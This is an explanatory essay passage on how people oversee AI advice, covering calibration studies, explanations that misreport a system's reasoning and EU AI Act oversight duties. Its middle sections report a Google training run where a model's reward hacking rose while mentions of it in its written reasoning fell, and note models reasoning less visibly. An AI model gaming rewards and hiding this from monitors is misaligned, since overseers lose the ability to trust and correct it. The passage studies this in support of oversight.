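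Mishra and colleagues point to more successful experiments, in which people got better at choosing which advice to follow after learning how likely a particular answer was to be right, or in which kinds of cases the AI tended to fail. The evidence suggests that confidence reports can help people tell right advice from wrong, but that a graph or a warning is not enough if people don't know what it means for the decision they are making.

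Overseers also need to know how good their own judgement is. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic puzzles with fallible AI advice. Some took a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial helped people who had overestimated themselves decide when to follow the AI. It made people who had underestimated themselves worse at deciding this, possibly because learning that they were better than they thought made them feel superior to the AI. Explanations of the AI's reasoning had no clear benefit for either group.

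More detail about accuracy isn't always better. He et al. cite a study in which people's preference for an algorithm's advice weakened when they saw a series of results instead of one average, apparently because the series was harder to understand.

### Explanations that misreport the process

All of this assumes that an explanation describes what the system did, but it may not. Peters's example was a program that attributed a prediction to a prisoner's age when the system had used ethnicity. Language models raise a similar problem. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may read this text as a record of how the model decided, although it may omit some of what led to the answer.

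A model in training may learn to earn rewards through shortcuts that don't do the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for these shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

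If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end, so an overseer who counted mentions would have thought that hacking had fallen by a tenth when it had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The penalised run was not part of any model that Google released. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use it to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

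Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers avoid this mistake. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why a team at the AI company Anthropic now focuses on reading models' internal activity directly. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Overseers who rely only on written reasoning will miss more as models do more of their work without writing it out.

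Tools that inspect internal activity don't depend on a model's own account, and Anthropic already uses some of them to monitor its models. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Specialists use these tools to look for misbehaviour, but a doctor or recruiter could not easily use them to judge a single recommendation.

An inaccurate explanation may make an overseer more comfortable with a system but less able to predict when it will fail. Checking the answer against independent evidence, such as a source or a test result, avoids this problem because that evidence is just as useful when the explanation is wrong.

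### What the EU AI Act asks for

Khanna and colleagues say the European Union's AI Act requires explanations for high-risk systems. These include systems for hiring, lending and policing, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's requirements are more varied than Khanna and colleagues describe.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also include its performance for particular groups of people. They have to cover the system's ability to explain its output only where this applies. Article 13 is therefore firmer about disclosing accuracy than about disclosing how the system reaches its output. Figures for particular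 groups and circumstances are more useful to overseers than a single average because they help show which recommendations to doubt.

Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also allow them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Khanna's students underestimated by 23% how persuasive advice with explanations would be, so they probably would not have noticed how much it was affecting them. The article sets no minimum share of a system's mistakes that overseers must catch, although a company could measure the share they do catch by mixing known errors into the recommendations.

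Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers uses such as hiring and lending, but not medical devices that count as high-risk only because of product safety law. A job applicant could use the explanation to point out that the employer had the wrong qualifications on file. Such explanations help people find errors because they know facts about themselves that neither the system nor its overseer has.

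The requirements in Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.
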